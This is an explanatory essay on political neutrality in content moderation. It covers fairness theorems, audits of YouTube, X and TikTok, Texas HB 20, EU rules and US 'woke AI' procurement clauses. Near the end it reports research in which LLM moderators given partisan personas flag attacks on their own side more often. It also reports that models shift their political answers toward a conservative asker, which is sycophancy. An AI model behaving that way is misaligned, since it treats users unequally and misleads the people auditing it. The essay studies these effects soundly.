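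Researchers disagree about whether equal error rates are the right test. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a large academic debate about whether unequal error rates matter at all. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks they are meaningful but should be used only as diagnostics, never as constraints a system must satisfy. On this view, a platform that found unequal rates would investigate. It might find that its software misreads one side's jokes, which it should fix, or that one side writes more posts close to the line.

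Methods for equalising error rates typically set a separate threshold for each group. To use them, a platform would have to guess each writer's politics, and it might then remove a sentence from one side while leaving up the same sentence from the other. The platform would give up neutral application to make the filter's effects more equal.

Instead of choosing one fairness criterion, a platform could check every criterion it can think of, but Smola and Smola prove that no finite set of checks can certify fairness. As long as the two groups' data differ, some further comparison will show a difference, even if the groups' base rates are equal. Many of the remaining differences may be harmless, such as a difference in the length of posts. But a filter that treats left and right equally may still treat trade unionists and environmentalists differently, and no general proof can rule that out.

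Dai and Xiao would still keep the conflicting measures, because each expresses something that some people mean by fairness. If a platform reports only precision, its reports leave out the complaint of the innocent writer on side A. Publishing all the measures lets outsiders see which kind of equality the platform has given up, though it doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Where the base rates come from

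The theorems assume that each post either breaks the rule or doesn't, and that somebody knows which. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "correct" answer. For a criminal defendant, a later arrest provides an imperfect outside check, since it depends on whom the police arrest. But no later event reveals whether a post was extremist, so the base rates come from people applying a definition.

A different definition can reverse which side has the higher base rate. Suppose 150 of side A's 200 forbidden posts praise sabotage of property and 50 praise attacks on people, while 20 of side B's 100 praise sabotage and 80 praise attacks. A rule that covers both kinds gives base rates of 2% for side A and 1% for side B. A rule limited to attacks on people gives 0.5% and 0.8%, so side B now breaks the rule more often. This choice arises in practice, since British law and Meta's definition of terrorism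 differ over damage to property. A perfect filter built on either rule would meet the criteria for equal error rates and equal precision, but each side would have reason to prefer the rule that it breaks less often than the other side does.

Biased labels are harder to notice. Suppose side A wrote 100 forbidden posts, but labellers who dislike its politics also marked 100 of its permitted posts as forbidden. A filter that copied their labels exactly would appear to make no errors on either side, although half of its removals from side A would be wrong. To discover this, the platform would need labels from people with different politics.

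The base rate also depends on which posts the platform counts. Suppose side A's members write another 10,000 posts, all about gardening, and the filter correctly leaves them up. Side A then has 20,000 posts, of which 200 break the rule, so its base rate falls to 1%. Its false positive rate falls to 40/19,800, or 0.20%, and its removal rate to 1%. Both sides are now equal on all three criteria, although the filter treats every political post as before. A comparison of the two sides should therefore count only political posts, or explain why it includes others.

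### Neutrality towards values

These criteria compare results, while *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) considers which values produce them. It proposes that a system is neutral only if no value outside its aim influences how it delivers results. For example, a search engine aims to rank pages by relevance, so it isn't neutral if it moves a rival company's relevant pages down the list to make money.

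Phillips-Brown argues that this kind of neutrality is impossible for most systems because their aims don't settle every decision. Suppose a child searches for "hurricane", and one page describes an obscure storm in detail while another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina. Relevance doesn't determine how much weight to give to detail and how much to how well known the storm is. Whoever designs the ranking has to decide on some other basis, such as which option takes less computation.

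Extremism also has several parts, such as violence and hostility to democracy. People weigh them differently, and the aim of removing extremism doesn't determine the weights. Thresholds raise the same problem. In Phillips-Brown's example, software flags children at high risk of abuse, but its aim doesn't determine whether "high" starts at 10%, 20% or 50%.

Picking at random among the reasonable options doesn't solve this. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first draws a party and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance. Similarly, a platform that can review only some of its doubtful removals could choose at random from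 all of them or give each political side half of the reviews, but usually not both.

Some bias is still avoidable. Phillips-Brown distinguishes between outside values that complement a system's aim and those that override it. A platform's values complement the aim when they settle a question the aim leaves open, such as how heavily to weigh violence. If the platform spares a politician's post that clearly meets its own definition, its interests have overridden the aim. Critics can object to both, but in the first case they should argue about which values the platform used, since it had to use some.

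Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some arguments of this type hasty but agrees that building such systems inevitably involves value judgements. Choosing a narrower aim, such as removing copies of one video, still requires a political judgement, but it is made when setting the aim rather than when running the filter.

Phillips-Brown's definition also allows a neutral filter to favour one party or political system, if its aim is to protect that party or system. Most people wouldn't call such a filter neutral, but a Chinese filter that did nothing but protect the socialist system could be neutral in this sense. Phillips-Brown accepts that neutrality depends on the aim and concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. When a company calls its filter neutral, critics can therefore still ask whether the filter's aim is good.

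Fisher, Appel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), partly because the moderate position between left and right is itself political. They still think developers should try to be more neutral, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A filter's designers could likewise rule out special treatment for politicians even if they can't find a neutral definition of extremism.

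### Masnick's "impossibility theorem"

In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, a 2019 post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick claims that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". People often cite the post alongside the mathematical results, but its argument is informal. Masnick modelled the name on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) summarises it, Arrow proved that no method of combining people's differing preferences into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Masnick says he won't formalise his claim. He doesn't define "well", state any conditions or give a proof, and he invites readers to assume the claim is true unless they can disprove it.

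Masnick makes two main arguments, one about disagreement and one about scale. The first is that people whose posts are removed will usually think the decision was wrong, and that moderation depends on judgement calls about which reasonable people differ. At a conference, he and his colleagues asked moderation specialists to decide eight cases, and the specialists weren't unanimous on any of them. But courts and examiners do useful work without unanimity, and trained annotators with detailed guidelines have agreed far more often than people left to their own opinions.

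Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so a system that judged 99.9% of them correctly would still make 350,000 mistakes. That is a good reason not to expect perfection, but it doesn't show that the system is bad, because the error rate would be the same if people uploaded only a thousand photos. *Improving Section 230, Preserving Democracy and Protecting Free Speech* (2023) suggests judging platforms by error rates in random samples instead of by individual mistakes, perhaps allowing Facebook 1% and a start-up 5%. Wrongful removals and missed violations would need separate limits, though, because a filter that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate if one post in a thousand breaks a rule.

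Masnick's conclusion is more modest than his title, since he thinks platforms can improve and that people should point out their failures. His objections largely wouldn't apply to a small forum whose members all shared one view of extremism, but the fairness theorems still could. If the forum's two factions broke the rules at different rates, Chouldechova's equation would still constrain its imperfect filter.

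Masnick observes that a journalist who looks for a large platform's bad decisions will easily find some. When a filter makes hundreds of thousands of errors a day, supporters of every party can collect real examples of their own side's posts being wrongly removed, even if the filter treats all sides alike. These examples prove that the filter makes mistakes, but showing political bias requires comparing error rates between the sides.

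## Measurements of political skew in moderation

A platform that removes a larger share of one party's posts may be biased, or that party's supporters may break the rules more often. Equal removal rates would not show whether the platform is biased either. If one group breaks the rules in 2% of its posts, a platform that removes 1% of each side's posts leaves up at least half of that group's violations. To tell bias from fair enforcement, an auditor has to know which posts broke the rules, and outsiders rarely do. Researchers have instead measured things they can see, such as swear words or links to unreliable news sites, and checked whether these explain the difference in removal rates.

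### YouTube comments and Twitter suspensions

In August 2018 President Trump said that technology companies were "totally discriminating" against conservative voices. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson tested a version of this claim in *Bias Misperceived* (2019), using 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They collected the comments in January 2018, checked again in June, and treated the missing ones as moderated. They classed each video as left- or right-leaning according to whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its publisher's website.

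Comments had disappeared at a rate of 2.35% under left-leaning videos and 4.20% under right-leaning ones. But comments under right-leaning videos contained more swear words, a category that included racial slurs. Those videos also drew more dislikes, and fact-checkers had more often rated them false. To allow for this, the researchers used a model to estimate how likely each comment was to come from a right-leaning video. The model used features such as these, along with how far the channel was from the political centre and whether the comment came after a fact-check. The researchers then compared comments from left- and right-leaning videos that had similar estimates. After this matching, the rates were 2.51% for the left and 2.52% for the right.

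In their 2020 paper, Jiang and colleagues presented the same data as a test of two fairness criteria. YouTube failed independence because the raw removal rates differed. It passed separation because the rates no longer differed after matching. This is a looser test than comparing error rates, since nobody had judged which comments broke YouTube's rules. In place of that judgement, the researchers used the measured features, including word categories they had chosen because those categories predicted removal. One category covered words such as "lie", "propaganda" and "bias", which were more common under right-leaning videos. If YouTube had wrongly removed comments for using those words, the matching would have hidden the mistake.

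The researchers also labeled the politics of each video rather than each commenter, so some of the comments removed from right-leaning videos may have come from left-wing critics. They couldn't tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. But they found that their left-right result held even if commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, provided the share was the same on both sides.

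The gap was much larger on Twitter. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 users drawn at random from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

Mosleh's team compared the news the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake-news. By these ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The difference was about the same when the team used ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, showed a similar link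 between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore probably have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters. The study doesn't show that Twitter applied such a rule neutrally, or at all, and Mosleh concedes that it can't rule out bias. Two gaps of similar size can have different causes, and the period included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Twitter may have suspended many accounts over violence or conspiracy theories, regardless of which news sites they had linked to.

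### Newer audits

Both studies describe platforms that have since changed. Twitter, now X, has replaced professional fact-checking with Community Notes, in which users propose corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. If biased fact-checkers had caused the earlier gap, this system should have closed it.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 Community Notes that users proposed in English on X between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written the post in 60% of these cases, and in 70% of the 19,569 cases where raters found the note helpful. Among the notes rated helpful, 2.3 times as many were on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, although a random sample of posts suggested that Democrats posted more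 on X. The ratio was 1.7 or 2.1 with simpler methods of inferring a user's party. It might also partly reflect how many people saw each post, since a widely seen post has more chances to attract a note.

Many current complaints are about posts that stay up but seem to reach fewer people. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 readings as separate observations, one side of a topic appeared to get less reach (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). But repeated readings of the same video are not independent, and when they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts, which matters because the researchers measured views per follower, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in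 Arabic.

With so few accounts, they could rule out moderate or large effects but not small ones. Ibrahim and Girmay also point to evidence of a skew in the other direction. An experiment on Twitter compared users who had its ranking algorithm with a randomly chosen group who didn't, and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries.

Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 TikTok posts about Germany's 2025 federal election for *PoliTok-DE* and, in a later update, checked which had disappeared after 16 months. The AfD appeared in 42.6% of all the posts and 49.8% of the missing ones. That means about 46% of posts that mentioned the party had disappeared, compared with 35% of the rest. Posts that mention the party include attacks on it, and creators had themselves withdrawn about two thirds of all the missing posts, so the difference does not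 prove censorship.

That share is higher than any that Jiang and colleagues tried in their YouTube simulation. The comparison is rough because the German researchers waited much longer, and creators withdraw more posts as time passes. Still, the share shows that counting every missing post as a platform removal can be misleading.

### Moderators who take sides

Clearer evidence of political bias comes from volunteer moderators. *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) is an interview with Justin Huang, whose team studied more than a hundred local forums on Reddit. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and Huang says this happened on both sides. Reddit leans left on average, as did these forums, so right-wing commenters would face hostile moderators more often even if left-wing and right-wing moderators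 were equally biased.

The size of the bias seems to vary. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) studied a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters. According to Jiang and colleagues, the group's moderators removed unpopular views more often, but the effect was negligible compared with the total amount of moderation. In an experiment described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, people who strongly identified with a cause deleted about 13–18% more comments that opposed their views than comments that agreed with them. People who identified less strongly deleted 0–9% more.

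Language models can imitate this behaviour. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave open models descriptions of invented people with strong left-wing or right-wing views and had the models judge posts aimed at political groups. The table shows the share of posts that each model labelled hateful.

| Model | Posts against left-wingers: left persona | Posts against left-wingers: right persona | Posts against right-wingers: left persona | Posts against right-wingers: right persona |
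|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smallest model flagged more posts when it had a left-wing persona, whichever side the posts attacked. The two larger models more often flagged attacks against their assigned side. On a general hate-speech dataset, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy, so a platform that checked only accuracy could miss this skew. Although the two personas can be fairly compared on the same posts, attacks on the left can't be fairly compared with attacks on the right, because the posts differed and one set may have been nastier.

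A platform wouldn't normally give its moderation model a partisan persona, so these results show what a model can do, not how a working filter behaves. Default behaviour is also hard to audit. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers to political questions moved to the right when the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican, and changed much less when it described someone on the left. The study used opinion questions rather than moderation decisions, but a prompt that resembles a test of political bias may change an AI moderator's answers too, so an auditor should at least use the platform's own prompt.

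### The contested control variable

The audits that try to explain a partisan gap rely on some measure of misconduct, so a critic who rejects the measure can reject the explanation. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by assuming that the fact-checkers in their study were biased. When they assumed a slight bias against the right and counted right-leaning videos rated "mostly true" as true, the matched removal rates still did not differ significantly. When they assumed a severe bias and also counted those rated "half true" as true, YouTube appeared biased against the right. Assuming a severe bias against the left instead made YouTube appear biased against the left. The data can't be used to determine which assumption is correct.

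Auditors still have to make this choice when they use software to measure misconduct. *F*** You Biden* (2026) reports that Republican posts on X scored as more toxic than Democratic ones, but that Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies. The differences were small. Accounts labelled Republican also sent nearly three times as many replies to the other side as accounts labelled Democratic did. To judge which side behaved worse, an auditor would have to decide how to count posts and replies.

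Which side appears more toxic also depends on the subject. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that right-leaning posts were more often toxic on most issues, but left-leaning posts had higher toxicity scores on the economy, healthcare and guns. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages from members of Congress people shared on Twitter between 2009 and 2019, and found that liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. Platforms use the same kind of classifier to moderate. If it misreads one side's language, an audit that relies on it may repeat the platform's error and report that enforcement was fair.

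Choosing what to control for in an audit can be a political decision, even when it looks technical. Suppose a platform's software handled Arabic badly and showed Arabic posts to fewer people. An auditor who adjusted for language would find no bias against pro-Palestinian accounts, even though those accounts had lost much of their audience. The adjustment is right for testing whether the platform punishes an opinion, but wrong for testing whether people who hold that opinion get equal treatment. Meta's old rule on the word "shaheed" had a similar effect.

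### How far balanced raters help

Someone who thinks journalists are too left-wing to judge news sites can't easily dismiss Mosleh's result, because a politically balanced group that included ordinary Republicans produced the second set of ratings. Community Notes goes further, since a one-sided majority isn't enough to publish a note.

But only about 9% of the proposed notes received that agreement, so the published notes overrepresent cases on which people from different camps could agree. They may also reflect how willing each side is to criticise its own. If Democrats were more reluctant than Republicans to endorse notes against their own party, more notes on Republican posts would be published even if both parties misled people equally often. Renault and colleagues showed that the gap between the parties was wider among published notes than among proposed ones. This is evidence against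 explaining the gap simply by an excess of Democratic raters, but not necessarily against explaining it by Democrats' greater reluctance to criticise their own side.

The choice of which groups to balance on a panel also matters. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments to simulate teams of 20 moderators. They measured each group's protection as the share of the toxicity it perceived that moderation would remove. Even when the team matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users got the least protection. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users needed about 40% of the places before their protection equalled that of others, because a small group with its own standards is usually outvoted.

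The same problem could arise with teams balanced by party, which Chen and Lee didn't simulate. A panel split equally between Democrats and Republicans might have few socialists, libertarians or Muslims, and a panel balanced for the United States would not be balanced for India.

Finally, a balanced panel can agree that a site is untrustworthy and still disagree about whether users should lose their accounts for linking to it. Democrats and Republicans disagreed in this way about removing headlines they accepted were false. None of these audits measured extremism separately. A balanced panel would probably agree about direct calls to kill people, but it might well split over posts that justify past violence. An audit restricted to the agreed cases would be more credible, but it would leave out many of the posts where a biased moderator has the most freedom.

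### What platforms would have to release

Jiang and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve the content they remove, because outsiders cannot otherwise check the decisions. Auditors would also need to know whether the author, a volunteer, an employee or software removed each post, and under which rule. The German data show why, since public transparency reports omit posts that their authors withdraw.

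With that information, an audit could be fairly simple. Raters who didn't know the platform's decisions could judge samples of the removed posts. In the last section's example, they would find that about a fifth of each side's removals were mistakes. Auditors could use that share to estimate how often the filter removes permitted posts from each side.

Missed violations are harder to count. In the same example, the filter leaves up 9,800 of side A's posts, of which 40 break the rule, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about four violations. If platforms released the classifier's scores, auditors could sample more posts from just below the threshold, where violations should be more common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sample. To investigate complaints about reach, auditors would need ranking logs, because Ibrahim and Girmay note that it is impossible to tell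 from view counts what the platform promoted and what the audience chose to watch.

If platforms published the raters' individual answers as well, critics could recalculate the error rates with their own definition or a different mix of raters. A finding that held under several reasonable definitions would be much harder to dismiss. Auditors could also submit pairs of posts that differ only in the party they mention, to test whether the filter treats both parties alike. They wouldn't need to decide first whether either post is extremist, but they would still have to choose pairs that both sides accept as equivalent.

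Researchers' access to platform data has mostly narrowed. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and that X raised its prices for data. Releasing all removed posts would also expose private people and recirculate propaganda, so platforms would probably have to give vetted researchers access on secure systems instead.

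## Laws and orders that require neutral moderation

Politicians have demanded neutral moderation without waiting for auditors to show which platforms are biased. A law that requires neutrality has to define it clearly enough for companies to obey and courts to enforce, so its wording can be tested the same way as a filter's rules.

### A certificate of neutrality

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post and over decisions to remove posts. In June 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed taking this protection away from large companies that couldn't prove they were politically neutral. A press release from his office, *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity* (2019), called the protection a "sweetheart deal" that no other industry enjoys.

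The *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act*, a 2019 U.S. Senate bill, would have covered companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide or $500 million in annual revenue. Every two years, each company would have had to prove its neutrality by "clear and convincing evidence" to the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition. The bill treated moderation as biased if a company designed it to harm a political party, candidate or viewpoint, if it disproportionately restricted or promoted information from one of them, or if an employee made a decision in order to harm one.

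The rules on design and motive are about neutral application, while the rule on disproportion is about neutral effect. The bill didn't specify what removals should be proportionate to. When one side breaks a rule more often, even a perfect filter removes more of its posts. The commission would find that filter biased if it compared each side's removals with its total posts, but not if it compared them with its violations. To count violations, the commission would first have to decide which posts were extremist.

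A company could defend a lopsided practice as a business necessity if it had no political intent and lacked a less lopsided alternative. The bill counted as necessary any lawful act that advanced a company's growth or profits, unless the act was designed to appeal to people because of their political beliefs. Suppose advertisers leave because their ads appear beside posts that praise an attack on a mosque. Removing the posts would protect the company's revenue, but critics could argue that the company was trying to please advertisers who shared a political view, and the bill did not settle which description was right.

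In practice, the commissioners would have decided what neutrality meant. The think tank TechFreedom noted in *Hawley Proposes a Fairness Doctrine for the Internet* that a renewal would need four of the five commissioners' votes. Since no party may hold more than three seats, a full commission could have certified a company only with support from both parties, and any two commissioners could have withheld the certificate. TechFreedom compared the plan to the Fairness Doctrine, which once required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The law professor Goldman (2019), in *Comments on Sen. Hawley's "[Ending] Support for Internet Censorship Act"*, described the commission's proposed role as that of a government censorship board. The bill died without a vote, according to LegiScan's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019).

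### Texas and the two posts

Texas went further in September 2021, when Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 20. Under the ban it added to the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (2021), platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States may not "censor" people or posts because of a viewpoint. Censoring includes removing a post, "de-boosting" it or denying it equal visibility, so the ban also covers the quiet demotion of borderline content.

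Suppose one user writes "The embassy bombing was a heroic blow for justice" and another writes "The embassy bombing was a cowardly murder", and a platform removes only the first post. Both posts are about the same event and differ in the writer's opinion of it, so the platform appears to have discriminated by viewpoint.

HB 20 has exceptions for unlawful speech, direct incitement to crime and specific threats of violence against people because of characteristics such as race, religion or being a police officer. None clearly covers the first post. The writer praises a past attack without threatening anyone or urging another crime, and American law usually protects such praise. Speech coordinated with a designated terrorist group can be criminal, but this writer may have no connection with one. The platform must therefore keep both posts or remove both. Removing every opinion about the bombing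 would also prevent the victims' relatives from condemning it there.

The platform might reply that it removed the post because it could help recruit terrorists, not because of its viewpoint. A court might find this unconvincing, since the post would attract recruits by approving of the attack. HB 20 also lets platforms remove what federal law "specifically" authorises them to remove. If section 230's general protection for removing objectionable material counted as authorisation, the exception would be so broad that the law would forbid very little.

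HB 20 requires more than applying a rule equally to each political side. A platform that removes praise for IRA violence and for Ulster Volunteer Force violence treats Irish republicans and unionists alike, but it still treats people who approve of political violence differently from people who condemn it, as nearly every extremism rule does. A platform therefore can't comply with HB 20 and also enforce a rule like Meta's ban on glorification against lawful posts.

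The Texas wording is fairly easy to apply to the embassy posts, but it would be harder to apply where a platform's reasons for removing a post are unclear. Users can sue for a court order and legal costs, but they have to prove that the platform violated the law, and the company usually holds the evidence of why it removed a post.

Texas defended the ban by comparing platforms to common carriers, such as telephone companies, which have to serve everyone. On this view, a platform does not endorse a post by carrying it, just as a telephone company does not endorse what its callers say. In the law's opening findings, the Texas Legislature called platforms "central public forums" and said the largest were common carriers because of their market dominance. *Texas Governor Signs Bill Barring Social Media Companies From Censoring Views* (Evans, 2021) reports that Abbott called social media sites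 "our modern-day public square".

The platforms compare themselves to newspapers, which choose what to print. *The Supreme Court shuts down Texas's attempt to seize control*, an article on the website of their trade group, NetChoice, argues that HB 20 would have stopped them from suppressing posts by Nazis who advocate genocide. This is partly overstated, because the law's exceptions would cover direct incitement, but abstract praise for genocide could well be lawful.

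Neither comparison fits perfectly. Platforms rank billions of posts that no employee has read, whereas telephone companies don't rank conversations and newspaper editors read what they print.

### The Supreme Court's answer

In May 2022, the Supreme Court voted five to four to stop Texas from enforcing HB 20 while the case continued. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether platforms have a constitutional right to curate posts. According to the digital rights group EFF, the court that considered a similar Florida law found such a right, and the court that considered the Texas law did not.

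In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that neither court had examined the full range of the laws' applications, as courts must when someone challenges a law as a whole. For example, a rule might be unconstitutional for Facebook's main feed but valid for a private messaging service.

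Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still gave the lower courts strong guidance. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media* identifies three principles in it: compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, it remains expressive even if the editor excludes only a few posts among millions, and a government can't justify regulating moderation by an interest in "better balancing the marketplace of ideas". The last principle rules out the most natural reason for a neutrality law. Reason reported that four other justices joined the opinion in full. Justice Samuel Alito, who did not join it, dismissed much of its discussion of the platforms' feeds as nonbinding.

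Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, asked in a separate opinion whether any person has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply ask a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model decides what is hateful. Her question suggests that a company with a detailed written policy would have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that asks a model only whether a post is extremist.

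The Texas case returned to a trial court, and the Cato Institute expected a final resolution to take years. A later Texas bill, SB 1626, would stop platforms from adding their own commentary in a way that makes a post less visible because of its viewpoint. Under that bill, a warning label covering the post praising the embassy bombing could also count as discrimination.

### Europe's duty not to discriminate

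The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content would treat the embassy posts differently. It lets national authorities order a platform to remove such content within an hour. The definition includes glorifying terrorist acts in a way that advocates further offences and creates a danger that someone will commit them. It doesn't cover material shared for journalism, research, art or countering terrorism, or polemical views in public debate. The post condemning the bombing is therefore safe. The post praising it may be terrorist content, depending on whether it advocates further attacks and creates a danger of them.

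Platforms exposed to terrorist content must take measures against it in a "diligent, proportionate and non-discriminatory manner". This requires neutral application, since a platform would be discriminating if it removed glorification of jihadist attacks but left up equally dangerous glorification of neo-Nazi attacks. The regulation doesn't require equal removal rates or provide a statistical test for distinguishing bias from a real difference in what people post. It also allows platforms to favour opposition to terrorism over support for it.

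If HB 20 took effect, a platform that operates in Texas and Europe would need a different filter for each. A European order might require it to remove praise that it would have to leave up for readers in Texas.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not how platforms moderate users' posts. It is still relevant because platforms use some of the same models as moderators, and because its drafters also had to turn neutrality into instructions.

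The order requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its ban on manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. The order's wording is not neutral, because its only example of dogma is one side's ideas.

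The official guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), left out the example. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said the guidance read more like rules for high-risk contracts. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and collect documents from sellers. They may also ask for bias test results and details of what a model's safety filters block. The guidance sets no pass mark, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

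Agencies then had to write contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published its first draft as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the June draft, which was stricter about neutrality but looser in several other ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a separate clause. The table shows how the duty changed.

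| Contract text | What neutrality means | Effort required | How the government can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No manipulation for dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "Commercial efforts" | Its own tests, which it need not disclose |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Default answers don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | Must "ensure" it | Results of the contractor's tests, including prompt pairs where feasible |
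| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation for "ideological dogma" in general | Must "ensure" it | Its own tests, which it must disclose only if it acts on the results |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Factual answers that prioritise accuracy and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" | Its own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

Companies objected to the June draft. One industry coalition wrote that contractors who run or resell other companies' models generally can't "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final wording mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Companies can show reasonable efforts more easily than they can guarantee a result. But the government can still test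 for "unsolicited ideological content", and whoever writes the test will decide what counts as ideological.

The Energy Department's definition comes closest to covering every political side equally, but taken literally, it conflicts with the duty to be truthful. If a user asks whether the Holocaust happened, a truthful answer disadvantages deniers' viewpoint. Officials would presumably put truth first in that case, but the clause doesn't rank the two duties, and many political questions mix disputed facts with disputed values.

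In December 2026 these texts all apply at the same time. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October as a policy the agency can use before formal rulemaking, which is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates they can adapt to each purchase, but told them that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. A company selling one model to several departments may therefore have to satisfy different definitions of neutrality, all derived from the same order.

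### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that politically neutral AI is impossible because bias enters through training data, algorithms and the way people use the systems, and because people disagree about what neutrality is. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the range of systems on offer. For example, a chatbot can decline to take a position or present several reasonable views. Each method has drawbacks. Declining withholds information, and presenting many views can make a weak one look respectable.

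Unlike a chatbot, a filter can't avoid taking a position on a post, because leaving the post up is also a decision. It can still be tested for unequal treatment, and platforms can give some decisions to users with opposing views, to each reader or to an independent body.

### Paired prompts

A tester can write two requests that differ only in political side and compare the responses. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, one prompt asked for an argument that the Democratic approach to healthcare was better, and the other asked for the same argument for the Republican approach. A language model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 treated 95% of pairs even-handedly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are now old, but the results showed that such a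 test can detect large differences between models.

OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic's questions worded in several ways, from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure depends on how many people ask about politics, so it is a weak measure of how the system handles political questions.

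Both companies tested their own products and used their own models as graders. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with the main grader on 92% of individual judgements. The two graders could still share a bias, and neither company was testing a filter.

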